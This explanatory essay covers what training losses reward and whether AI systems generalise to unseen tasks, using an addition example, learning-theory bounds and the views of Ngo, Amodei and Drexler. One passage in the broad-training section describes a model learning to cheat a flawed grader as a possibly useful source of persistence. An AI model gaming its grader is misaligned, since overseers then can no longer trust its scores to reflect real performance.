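# What a training loss rewards, and whether AI systems generalise to tasks they were not trained on

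## The problem: a loss scores the tasks it is given

In machine learning, a training loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples, and training consists of lowering that number. Nearly all current AI systems, from chess programs to the language models behind chatbots, are built using some version of this procedure. Their developers usually want more than good performance on the examples. A general-purpose system has to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance, and AI researchers disagree about whether and how this kind of training produces such systems.

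The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) argued in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* that a loss measures performance on particular tasks, while an artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs to do well on very different ones. AGI here means a system that does well across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. Ngo's point follows almost directly from how training works, but people still argue about his formulation of the problem.

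### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights (billions in a typical language model). Training starts from random weights and repeats the following steps. The network produces an output for each example in a batch. The loss function compares each output with the right answer and returns a penalty, which is larger for worse outputs. The training program then uses calculus to work out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average penalty, and adjusts each weight a little in that direction.

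In symbols, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its right answer and $\ell$ is the penalty. Each round replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\nabla L$ collects the slopes of the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. The sum runs over the $N$ training examples only. If two settings of the weights give the same outputs on those examples, they have the same loss, however far apart their outputs are on everything else. Developers often add a further term, called regularisation, that penalises (for instance) large weights. This does favour some solutions over others, but the extra term depends on the weights themselves and measures performance on no additional task.

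A model can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples. To check for this, developers keep some examples out of training and measure the model's errors on them afterwards. Doing well on this held-out test set is called train-to-test generalisation. The test examples are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training examples.

Language models go through at least two kinds of training, which differ in what they score. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model reads a huge body of text and assigns probabilities to each next piece of it. The penalty is large where the model gave a low probability to the piece that actually followed. Nobody has to tell the model which passages teach arithmetic and which teach French. As Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, observe, the objective does not explicitly encode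 skills such as translation or basic arithmetic, although models acquire them. (A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies nearly all language models.)

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward. The model acts in an environment, which is a setting with tasks and a scoring rule, such as a board game or a collection of mathematics problems with a program that checks the final answers. Pre-training scores the model's prediction of every piece of an existing text, whereas RL typically scores the outcome of something the model produced and makes the behaviour that led to high reward more likely. A correct proof by an unexpected route can earn full marks, and so can a lucky guess if the program checks only the answer. RL maximises a reward while pre-training minimises a loss, but putting a minus sign in front of the reward turns it into a loss, so the difference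 doesn't matter for the present problem. The reward scores the model on the tasks that the environment supplies.

### Ngo's claim

Ngo wrote that every evaluation of the training loss is based on a model's performance on a specific task, so "we don't have any principled ..." for performing that task in a way that generalises to a wide range of unseen ones. He thought this problem was similar in theory to the familiar one of generalising from the training set to the test set, but much broader in practice, because a generally intelligent system must handle tasks very different from those it trained on.

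Training on many tasks at once does not change the logic. If $L_k$ is the loss on task $k$, the loss on a mixture of tasks is a weighted sum,

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta)$$

and a task outside the mixture has weight zero. Adding it to the mixture gives it a positive weight, but then it is no longer an unseen task. Ngo expected a wide range of training tasks to fall far short of everything people would want an AGI to do, and although he thought regularisation would help, he saw little understanding of how much.

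As evidence, Ngo cited chess, Go and the video game StarCraft. Each had seemed to require general intelligence, but training produced systems that were very good at the game and useful for nothing else. He concluded that neural networks are good at doing exactly what they get feedback on, and that large ones can even memorise random feedback. He then asked how common it is for a training environment to lead readily to general intelligence.

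Developers could train systems directly on the tasks they care about. Elsewhere in 2020, Ngo granted that this might work for many tasks where data is plentiful, perhaps even most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He gave the job of a chief executive as an example of where it would fall short. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the company's culture, its rivals and years of future events. Simulating all that looks close to impossible, and there are far too few chief executives to supply millions of examples. A system that did the job well would have to learn most of its skill from other tasks.

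The claim is about what the loss rewards, and it does not imply that models fail on unseen tasks. A model may do something useful that nobody scored, because its solution to the scored tasks also happens to work on other tasks. Whether that happens depends on which solution training finds, and a very small example is enough to show how several solutions can get the same score.

### An example: adding two numbers

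Suppose a developer trains a model to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs. The developer picks 8,000 at random for training and holds out the other 2,000. Three different solutions bring the training loss to zero.

The first solution is a lookup table that stores the 8,000 answers. Given a pair it has not stored, it can only guess.

A procedure for adding two-digit numbers does actual arithmetic. For 47 + 85, it adds the units to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds the tens and the carried 1 to get 13, writes 3, and puts the remaining 1 in front to give 132. Because it has no step for adding a hundreds column, it would also give 132 for 347 + 285, where the correct answer is 632.

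General carrying is the method children learn at school. It repeats the same step on each column until none are left, and gives 632 for 347 + 285.

| Solution | 8,000 training pairs | 2,000 held-out pairs | Three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | all correct | guesses | guesses |
| Two-digit procedure | all correct | all correct | fails |
| General carrying | all correct | all correct | all correct |

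The held-out pairs distinguish the table from the two procedures. The difference would be less clear if the table ignored the order of the two numbers. With a random split, the reverse of a held-out pair is usually in the training set, so that table would get nearly 80% of the test right. The held-out pairs can't distinguish the two procedures from each other. Only longer sums can, and the loss includes none. Once the loss is zero, it also has no slope to move the model from one procedure to the other.

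*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) reports an experiment very close to this one (OOD, out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data). A tiny transformer trained on all 10,000 two-digit pairs, written in the form 49+07=056, got 92% of them right. Because the model had trained on these sums, that figure doesn't measure its accuracy on held-out pairs. The model scored 0.02% on three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, and 0.08% on the old sums when they were only rewritten with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056.

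Missing rules cannot explain the failure, because the two-digit sums contain all 200 cases of adding one column (two digits and a possible carry). For the same reason, Shintani warns against random test sets here. A simple baseline that pieces answers together from the column cases in the training pairs gets every sum in a random 20% hold-out right, but fails when the test withholds a particular kind of carry. The model's errors also looked a good deal like the two-digit procedure. No sum of two numbers below 100 exceeds 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 in training, and models that had adapted to the longer format still used that position to mark that a carry had arrived. A somewhat larger version eventually reached 82% on the hardest three-digit sums, after Shintani had added training examples aimed at each failure in turn, but by then the loss was scoring much of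 what the test measured.

This is one preprint about a deliberately minimal model, but the same pattern appears in larger models. Lee and colleagues trained transformers of about 10 million parameters (weights), which could add new pairs of numbers of the lengths they had trained on. Models trained on sums of up to seven digits failed at eight digits, and models trained on one-digit and three-digit sums failed at two digits. The second failure is odder because two digits falls between the trained lengths. Lee and colleagues describe the result as more than memorisation but less than an understanding of arithmetic. Increasing model size alone has not fixed the problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit addition, could not add 20-digit numbers.

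There are also clear successes. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the model to encode digit positions using the distances between digits, and models trained on 5-digit numbers could then do 15-digit sums. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, got much further with small networks that read, write and move on an unlimited grid, one cell at a time. They trained the networks on step-by-step records of sums of at most three digits (250 records for decimal addition), and the networks could then add numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The loss scored each written symbol and each move, and a very long sum repeats the same few steps. A model can therefore perform perfectly on tasks that have zero weight in the loss, as the 5,000-digit sums did. But the researchers had to choose the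 records and the network design to get this result.

Training need not find any of the three textbook solutions. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three mid-sized language models compute these same 10,000 sums, which the models answered with 77% to 98% accuracy. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, with cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and seem to add by a kind of rotation, like turning the hand of a clock. In one model the representation jumps sharply at 100, so Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that it treats three-digit numbers differently.

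Training can produce a lookup table when examples are scarce. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes small transformers trained on addition with a remainder (sums that wrap round at 113, as hours do at 12). Models trained on 60% or more of all pairs generalised to the remaining pairs at once. Those trained on 30% to 50% did so only after a delay, and those trained on 10% or 20% had still not done so after 40,000 passes through the data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) relies on the same effect, using a training share of only 20% to bring on a memorising phase. A model trained on 8,000 of the 10,000 ordinary sums would therefore probably learn a procedure rather than a table, but it is uncertain how far that procedure would extend.

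Ngo made a similar distinction in the AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He said that a system can rely on memorised heuristics in a narrow domain, but must learn more from less when it faces a wide range of environments, long time horizons or scarce data.

### How new is a new task?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a scale of generalisation in 2019. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new examples of a known task after training on plenty of similar ones. The 2,000 held-out sums test this, as do most test sets. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the builders did not foresee. Chollet's examples were a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract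 features with earlier ones. The only examples he could give were living things, above all humans. Ngo's worry concerns the upper part of the scale, which the held-out sums do not test.

Chollet also distinguished tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are new to its developers too. Developers can improve performance on any task they know about by adding training data or building knowledge into the design, and the score then reflects their foresight as much as the system's ability. For example, long sums were new to the networks of Papazov and colleagues, but the researchers knew the schoolbook method and had a hand-designed expert demonstrate it. Jelassi and colleagues found that their change of encoding failed for multiplication, and solved this by adding 10 to 50 long examples to the training set. This method is easy and effective when developers know what the test will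 require, but they can't use it for a task that nobody has thought of.

All of this assumes that we can say where one task ends and another begins, and Ngo conceded that the division is partly arbitrary. He gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which trained by playing against itself and then played humans, whose strategies and styles are different. One could call this a single task, or two tasks with successful generalisation from one to the other, though he noted that the two are clearly very similar either way. Three-digit addition is ambiguous in the same way, since it is a new task for a system that learned only a two-digit procedure, but not for one that learned how to carry in general. The ambiguity is hard to ignore in pre-training, where the loss defines a single task, predicting text, but the text itself involves an enormous number of tasks.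 We therefore learn little from a report that a language model solved an unseen task unless we know how different that task was from anything in the training data.

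## What learning theory guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a model's performance on its training examples carries over to examples it has not seen. Its central results hold for almost any task, but they depend on an assumption about where the new examples come from. A new task usually breaks that assumption, so the results usually don't resolve Ngo's worry.

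### New examples from the same source

The theory represents the source of the examples as a probability distribution, $D$. In the addition example, $D$ would give each of the 10,000 pairs the same probability. The $n$ training examples and the examples the model is given later are all drawn independently from $D$. The training error of a model $h$, written $\hat{E}(h)$, is the share of the training examples it gets wrong. Its expected error, $E(h)$, is the probability that it gets a new example from $D$ wrong. Developers can measure the training error, but they care about the expected error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the difference between the two the generalisation gap.

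Suppose the learner has to choose its model from a finite set $H$ containing $|H|$ candidates. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$|E(h) - \hat{E}(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the training error estimates the error on new data from $n$ random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But the learner picks its model after looking at the data, so it may pick one whose training error is low by luck. Adding up the chances for all $|H|$ candidate models shows that the chance of any estimate being off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

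If 1,000 bits are enough to describe each model, there are $2^{1000}$ possible models. That number has 302 digits, but the bound depends only on its logarithm, which is about 693. With a million examples and $\delta$ = 1%, the bound is $\sqrt{(693.1 + 5.3)/2{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.019. So a model that got 3% of its training examples wrong would get no more than about 4.9% of new ones wrong. Requiring near-certainty barely widens the gap (at $\delta$ = one in a million, it still rounds to 1.9 percentage points), but halving the gap takes four times as much data.

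The bound is useless for large neural networks if we simply count candidates. A billion bits of description and the same million examples give a gap of over 1,800 percentage points, but no error can exceed 100%. In a 2017 experiment discussed by Sterkenburg and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues gave the pictures in an image dataset random labels. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks generalised well when they trained on the true labels. Their success therefore can't be due to a small set of candidate functions.

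There are still two ways to get a useful bound. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues replace $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$, where $P$ is any assignment of prior probabilities to models, fixed before seeing the data, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023). If $P$ favours models with short descriptions, a huge network can still get a meaningful bound, provided that the trained network compresses well. The other way is to hold out a test set. A finished model is a single candidate, so 2,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate its expected error to within 3.6 percentage points at 99% confidence, whatever its size.

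All of these guarantees are about $D$. In the addition example, $D$ gives three-digit sums zero probability, so the two-digit procedure and general carrying both have an expected error of zero.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, showed the same thing with a small transformer. They trained it on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it openings that already broke this pattern, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of a's and b's. The counts were equal 43.7% of the time. Two other models, which had extra helpful or misleading training on such openings, reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the counts at very different rates.

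### A different distribution

Some theorems do cover test examples from a different source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that has learned from the email of existing users (the source, $S$) and has to work for a new user (the target, $T$). For every candidate model $h$ in $H$, they prove that

$$E_T(h) \le E_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

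where $E_S$ and $E_T$ are the expected errors on the source and on the target. (A further term covers the uncertainty from estimating $d$ with finite samples.)

Ordinary training and testing keep the first term on the right low. The second term, half the divergence $d$, compares how often two candidate models disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of candidates, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single candidate achieves. It goes up if, for example, one user reports a newsletter as spam and another reads it every week, because no single filter suits both.

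To see why the bound holds, let $h^*$ be the candidate that achieves $\lambda$. On target inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often than on the source, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the three terms of the bound.

All three terms may be small for two users' email, but for addition one of them is large. Let the source be two-digit sums and the target three-digit sums, and let $H$ include both the two-digit procedure and general carrying. (Ben-David and colleagues prove the theorem for yes/no answers, but the proof depends only on how often procedures disagree, so it also works for sums.) General carrying is always right, so $\lambda$ is zero. The two procedures never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 1.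 For a model with a perfect score on two-digit sums, the theorem therefore guarantees only that its error rate on three-digit sums is at most 100%, which is true of any model.

This is typical of very different tasks. A more flexible set of candidates is more likely to contain two models that agree on everything in training and disagree on everything else, and large neural networks are extremely flexible. The terms are also hard to know in advance. Developers can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires a sample of target inputs but no right answers. Measuring $\lambda$ requires the right answers as well, and developers have neither inputs nor answers for a task that nobody has thought of.

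An upper bound of 100% doesn't mean that the model will fail. The networks of Papazov and colleagues added 5,000-digit numbers perfectly, though this theorem would have guaranteed nothing about them. But the weakness isn't due to a careless proof. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined what any algorithm could guarantee with labelled examples from the source and only unlabelled inputs from the target. They found that neither a small divergence nor the existence of a candidate that does well on both source and target is enough on its own, even under the common assumption that any given input has the same right answer in both.

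One of their examples uses points on a line, where a candidate model assigns 1 to every point left of some cutoff and 0 to the rest. Source and target points alternate, a tiny distance apart, and all the source points are labelled 0 while all the target points are labelled 1. The two sets of inputs are almost identical by the divergence measure, and for each set there is a cutoff that makes no errors. But a learner that fits the source perfectly gets nearly every target point wrong. The case is artificial, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues grant that this kind of learning works in practice for animals, people and machines. They argue that some relationship between the two tasks must be responsible, and that theorists have not found assumptions that are both plausible and strong enough to guarantee success.

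### Treating tasks as the examples

A learner that has seen many tasks might work out what they have in common. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem by treating tasks the way standard theory treats examples. The learner gets $m$ examples of each of $n$ tasks, which are drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ that Baxter calls an environment. It then chooses a set of candidate models, $H$, from a family of such sets, aiming for one that contains a good model for whatever task comes next. Choosing the set amounts to choosing an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

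The measure of success is

$$E_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\Big[\min_{h \in H} E_P(h)\Big]$$

$E_Q(H)$ is the average, over tasks $P$ drawn from $Q$, of the error of the best model in $H$ for each task. Baxter proved that if $n$ and $m$ are large enough, then with high probability $E_Q(H)$ is at most the corresponding average on the training tasks plus a small $\varepsilon$. In his example of recognising different people's faces, a way of processing images that works for a large random sample of faces will probably work for new faces too.

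Unlike the earlier bounds, this guarantee covers new tasks. The learner still needs some examples of each new task, though fewer than if it started from nothing. The guarantee is also only about an average. If the average best error is 2%, up to a tenth of new tasks could still have a best error of 20% or more.

The theorem also requires more than 170,000 tasks for $\varepsilon$ = 10 percentage points and 99% confidence, even for the most limited family of sets. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and real problems can need far fewer. Baxter describes an experiment with Bartlett in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters, then used it to help learn 2,600 new ones.

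The most important condition for Ngo's problem is that the new task must come from $Q$. Baxter's theorem covers new tasks from the same distribution of tasks, just as the standard bound covers new examples from the same distribution of examples. A learner trained on a random sample of board games would get a guarantee about other board games from the same pool, but none about running a company. The original problem therefore recurs for tasks instead of examples.

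Defining $Q$ as "all useful tasks" doesn't help, because the theorem requires the training tasks to be random draws from $Q$. Developers use tasks that are easy to collect and score, and these are not a random sample of all useful tasks. A very broad training mixture may still come close enough in practice, but this has to be tested with experiments on task variety because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

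### No free lunch, and the reply from simplicity

The theorems cover only the training distribution, and even a cleverer learning algorithm could not go further without extra assumptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with a simple count. It considers an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose we learn that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and have to guess where it maps 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three facts, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible answers, with about 15 quintillion for each.

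Most people would guess 0, because $f(x) = x$ fits the data. But $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, wrapping round at 19, fits it just as well and gives 9, so the preference for $f(x) = x$ must come from the guesser. Similarly, there are $199^{2000}$ ways to fill in the 2,000 held-out sums with numbers from 0 to 198, all of which fit the training data, and ordinary addition gives one of them.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this into a general result, one of the no-free-lunch theorems. Every learning algorithm gets 50% of unseen examples right when its score is averaged equally over all possible yes/no labellings. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, does no better on this average than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst. Wolpert scores algorithms only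 on inputs outside the training set, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that this gives them no credit for merely reproducing their training data. The result also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. Wolpert found that some algorithms beat others on the same average when scored by squared error.

The theorem is consistent with the standard bound, which holds for every distribution, because the bound only limits the gap between training error and expected error. If someone picked the labels of a million different inputs at random, a learner with $2^{1000}$ candidates would almost certainly find none that fitted them well. Its training error and expected error would both be near 50%, so the gap would be small. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that, without assumptions about the problem, a theorem can guarantee that a learner will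 not overfit (do much worse on new data than on the training data) or that it will not underfit (do badly on both), but it cannot guarantee both.

The same counting argument applies to tasks. Suppose a learner has seen any number of complete functions in sequence. Every possible next function is consistent with that history, and each begins the same number of possible continuations. Past success with an inductive bias therefore does not logically prove that it will succeed next time. Baxter's theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that all the tasks come from one fixed $Q$.

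Goldblum and colleagues reply that the uniform average describes a world very unlike ours. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program in some fixed language that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all possible data is incompressible. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Averaging over all possible labellings therefore means averaging almost entirely over noise, which no method could learn. Real data, by contrast, can be compressed. A few lines of code generate the whole addition table, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many real datasets far below their original size, even after counting the bits needed to store the network and the code.

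The other half of their reply is that neural networks are biased towards simple data. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged each row into a small picture, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. The networks did well, although the pictures had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. A bound on the networks' error based only on how far they could be compressed after training came close to the measured test error. In another experiment, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences as their complexity rose. Networks of the GPT-2 design also gave higher probability to simple sequences before training, when their weights were still random.

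This removes one objection to general-purpose AI, that no-free-lunch theorems show every problem needs its own specially designed learner. The spread of transformers across text, images and tables also suggests that a single design can work for many kinds of problem. However, the experiments with tables concern a general-purpose learner that gets training data for each task. The image networks, for example, trained on airline delays before predicting them. Ngo's problem is about a trained model facing a task for which it has no training data. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the problems that no-free-lunch theorems describe from failures on test data unlike the training data.

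A preference for simplicity might still help with unseen tasks if the simplest solution to the training tasks were also the one that extends furthest. Whether it is depends on what counts as simple. As a computer program, a general procedure for carrying is short, because a loop repeats one step for every column. In a transformer without a scratchpad, each pass through the network does a fixed amount of computation, so a procedure with exactly two column steps may be easier to build than the general one. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this limit prevents transformers from implementing many simple algorithms that would generalise well. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference is a preference for simplicity in some description language.

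Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection. They point out that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the size of the set of candidate models, and they know of no theorem that connects it to the simplicity of an individual model. The standard bound would apply unchanged to a small set made up entirely of convoluted models. The version that Goldblum and colleagues use also holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours convoluted models. Their reply therefore rests on the empirical claim that real data is simple in roughly the sense in which networks prefer simple functions. The evidence for this claim is fairly good on the datasets they tried, but experiments on which solutions training finds are needed to show whether it extends from new examples to new tasks.

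Ebtekar and colleagues try to define the best possible bias. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts by combining all computer programs and giving more weight to shorter ones. They let the programs look up everything the learner already knows, so a program's length is measured relative to that knowledge. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its own code contains extra information about the data. No computer can run this method, and they describe the evidence that current networks resemble it as preliminary. But if they are right, a trained model's success on an unseen task comes from its initial bias and from whatever its training data happened to reveal about that task. The training data's contribution could be large for a model trained on much of the internet.

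### Rare skills in an average loss

The discussion so far has treated each task as either inside or outside the training distribution. Pre-training on huge amounts of text gives a vast number of tasks some positive weight, but the weight is often very small, so errors on many of them add little to the loss $\sum_k w_k L_k$.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its loss on a token, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The training loss is the average over all tokens. Lowering the loss on a token by one nat means giving that token about 2.7 times as much probability, for example 13.6% instead of 5%.

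Consider a skill that matters for one token in a million, and suppose that acquiring it improves the prediction of those tokens by one nat. The average loss falls by

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1 \text{ nat} = 0.000001 \text{ nats}$$

or a millionth of a nat. A slight improvement in punctuation, worth a hundredth of a nat on one token in ten, lowers the average by a thousandth of a nat, which is a thousand times as much. The rare skill also comes up irregularly. If training uses batches of a million tokens and the relevant tokens are scattered at random, about 37% of the batches contain none of them.

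A model can still learn the skill despite the small weight. In ten trillion tokens, the relevant tokens would appear ten million times, and a model with the lowest possible loss would have to predict them as well as anyone could. But real models have limited capacity and finite training, so the order in which improvements reduce the loss matters. Minimising the average favours skills that come up often, improve predictions a lot when they do, and take little capacity to learn. The average weights all tokens equally, however much they matter to people, so the one figure that decides who owes what in a long contract counts no more than any "the" in it.

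Skills that many tasks share have an advantage. Suppose a thousand tasks each affect one token in a million, and all require keeping track of where objects are. A trick that works for one task lowers the loss on one token in a million, while a general method of tracking objects lowers it on one in a thousand. This is probably the best reason to expect a loss on a broad mixture of tasks to favour general methods, although the advantage comes entirely from tasks in the mixture.

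A very low loss is weak evidence that a model has a particular rare skill. Reizinger and colleagues proved this for one kind of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They started with an ideal model that has this ability and changed its predictions only after certain long prompts full of examples. Such prompts are so improbable in the training text that the change in average loss can be arbitrarily small, yet the altered model answers them incorrectly. Real language models learn from examples in their prompts, so something other than a nearly perfect loss must explain why.

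Developers can give a rare task more weight by collecting more examples of it or repeating the ones they have. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed this for a learner that minimises $\alpha E_T + (1-\alpha)E_S$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the weight on the target task. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda)$. The bound is zero when all the weight is on the target, because the difference between the two tasks then no longer matters. If the target has only a millionth of the weight, the bound is 99.9999% of what it would be if the target were missing from the mixture.

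## Three views of where general ability will come from

Learning theory does not settle whether a system trained on one collection of tasks will do well on very different ones, so AI researchers rely on other evidence, and they disagree. Some expect general ability to come from training on a broad enough mixture of tasks. Others expect developers to keep adding tasks until the mixture contains nearly everything people want done. A third group thinks current training lacks something important, but its members disagree about whether the problem is the tasks or how models learn from them.

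Developers who hold these views respond differently when a model fails at something new. One who trusts in breadth will widen the whole training mixture. One who trusts in coverage will build training tasks for that particular failure. One who thinks something is missing will doubt that either remedy would fix the underlying problem. Many people mix these positions, and the same new training tasks can serve both breadth and coverage.

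### Broad training is enough

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, defended broad training in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. His hypothesis dates from a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He holds that clever techniques matter very little and that progress depends on about seven things. Four are the amount of computation, the quantity of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep rewarding improvement as training grows. He thinks text prediction and RL both provide such an objective. Two more keep the computation numerically stable. The last is the quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad.

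Amodei illustrates the effect of breadth with GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. He says generalisation appeared only once the training text came from all over the web, and he thinks RL is now going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other kinds of task. He expects generalisation to increase as the range widens.

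Patel objected that some companies now specialise in teaching models to use particular software, such as the workplace messaging program Slack, which seems pointless if models will soon learn such things as they work. Amodei, speaking only for his own company, answered that it does not aim to teach every skill. Pre-training never exposed a model to every way of putting words together either. He said developers collect a large variety of RL tasks for the same reason they once collected a large variety of web pages, "because we want to generalize". On this view, a Slack environment would be like one web page in the training text, useful mainly for what it has in common with the rest.

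Amodei also recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. The model was in effect fitting a line to the data, though not very well, and it had never seen that exact problem. He expected such in-context learning to supply much of what a particular job requires. A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can start work once the code is in its prompt. He thought that broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he did not claim to know. He saw a good chance that models would also be able to keep learning on the job within a year or two, but thought most of the economic effect could come without that ability.

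Amodei gave 90% odds of reaching that level within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel replied that this worry suggests a lack of faith in generalisation, because people get good at things whether or not anyone can grade the results. Amodei answered that he already saw substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and that he had only a partial failure in mind. He offered no measurements, and he runs a company that sells such models, so his claim about generalisation needs independent evidence.

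Most of Amodei's case extrapolates from what happened before. Some alignment researchers have proposed that the pattern could continue because general abilities lower almost any loss. Remembering what happened earlier, checking one's own work and having an accurate picture of the world all help with predicting an encyclopedia article, repairing a program and winning a video game. Training on nearly any demanding mixture of tasks should therefore favour these abilities, as it favoured the general method of tracking objects in the earlier example.

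If the argument is right, developers don't need to design their tasks very carefully. A developer might mean to train a model on weather records but load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model would be a poor source of weather data, but it would still learn from the articles. Even an environment with a flawed grader may help. The model may learn to cheat, but cheating a fairly good grader takes persistence and ingenuity, which are useful in other tasks.

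Capable models can also repair some of their own faults. Imagine that a quirk of the training data has taught a model to expect the answers to logarithm problems to begin with a 2. Later it uses a logarithm while modelling a suspension bridge in a storm, and the results make no sense. A good enough model will trace the error back and redo the calculation without the bad habit, even though nobody ever scored it on bridges. This would make it easier to get from the training tasks to unfamiliar ones. (Researchers who make this argument about abilities don't extend it to values. A wrong calculation gets caught because something stops working, but a model with slightly wrong goals may see nothing to correct.)

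The weak point is the assumption that training will find general abilities if they would lower the loss. A strong general reasoner could presumably learn to play excellent chess, yet training on chess has produced programs that only play chess. Defenders of breadth can reply that chess is one closed task, and that learning separate tricks becomes an inefficient way to lower the loss when there are thousands of different tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how much variety is enough.

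### Cover the tasks

In what Ngo called the "task-based approach", developers build systems that do well at many tasks by optimising them for each one. He contrasted this with a generalisation-based approach, in which a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on what it has learned elsewhere. He compared the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still have to adapt to each use. He saw the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, and was confident that the task-based one would be the first to produce superhuman self-driving cars.

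Adding tasks to the training mixture did not count as a solution to Ngo's problem, but supporters of coverage think it removes the need for one. A company that wants help with its tax returns has no reason to care whether the system was trained on tax returns or generalised to them from other tasks.

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops this idea at length. He proposes what he calls comprehensive AI services, a large collection of AI systems that each perform certain tasks as a service. One of the services is developing new ones, so when someone needs AI for a new task, the existing systems help to build and train a suitable system. The collection can then be as general as anyone likes, although no single model in it has to be general. Drexler argues that people confuse the capacity to learn with competence at a task, which AI developers can separate. A human surgeon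 has to do her own learning, whereas a company can train an AI system in one place and use the finished product in another. He also expects AI to automate much of AI research, which would speed up the production of new services.

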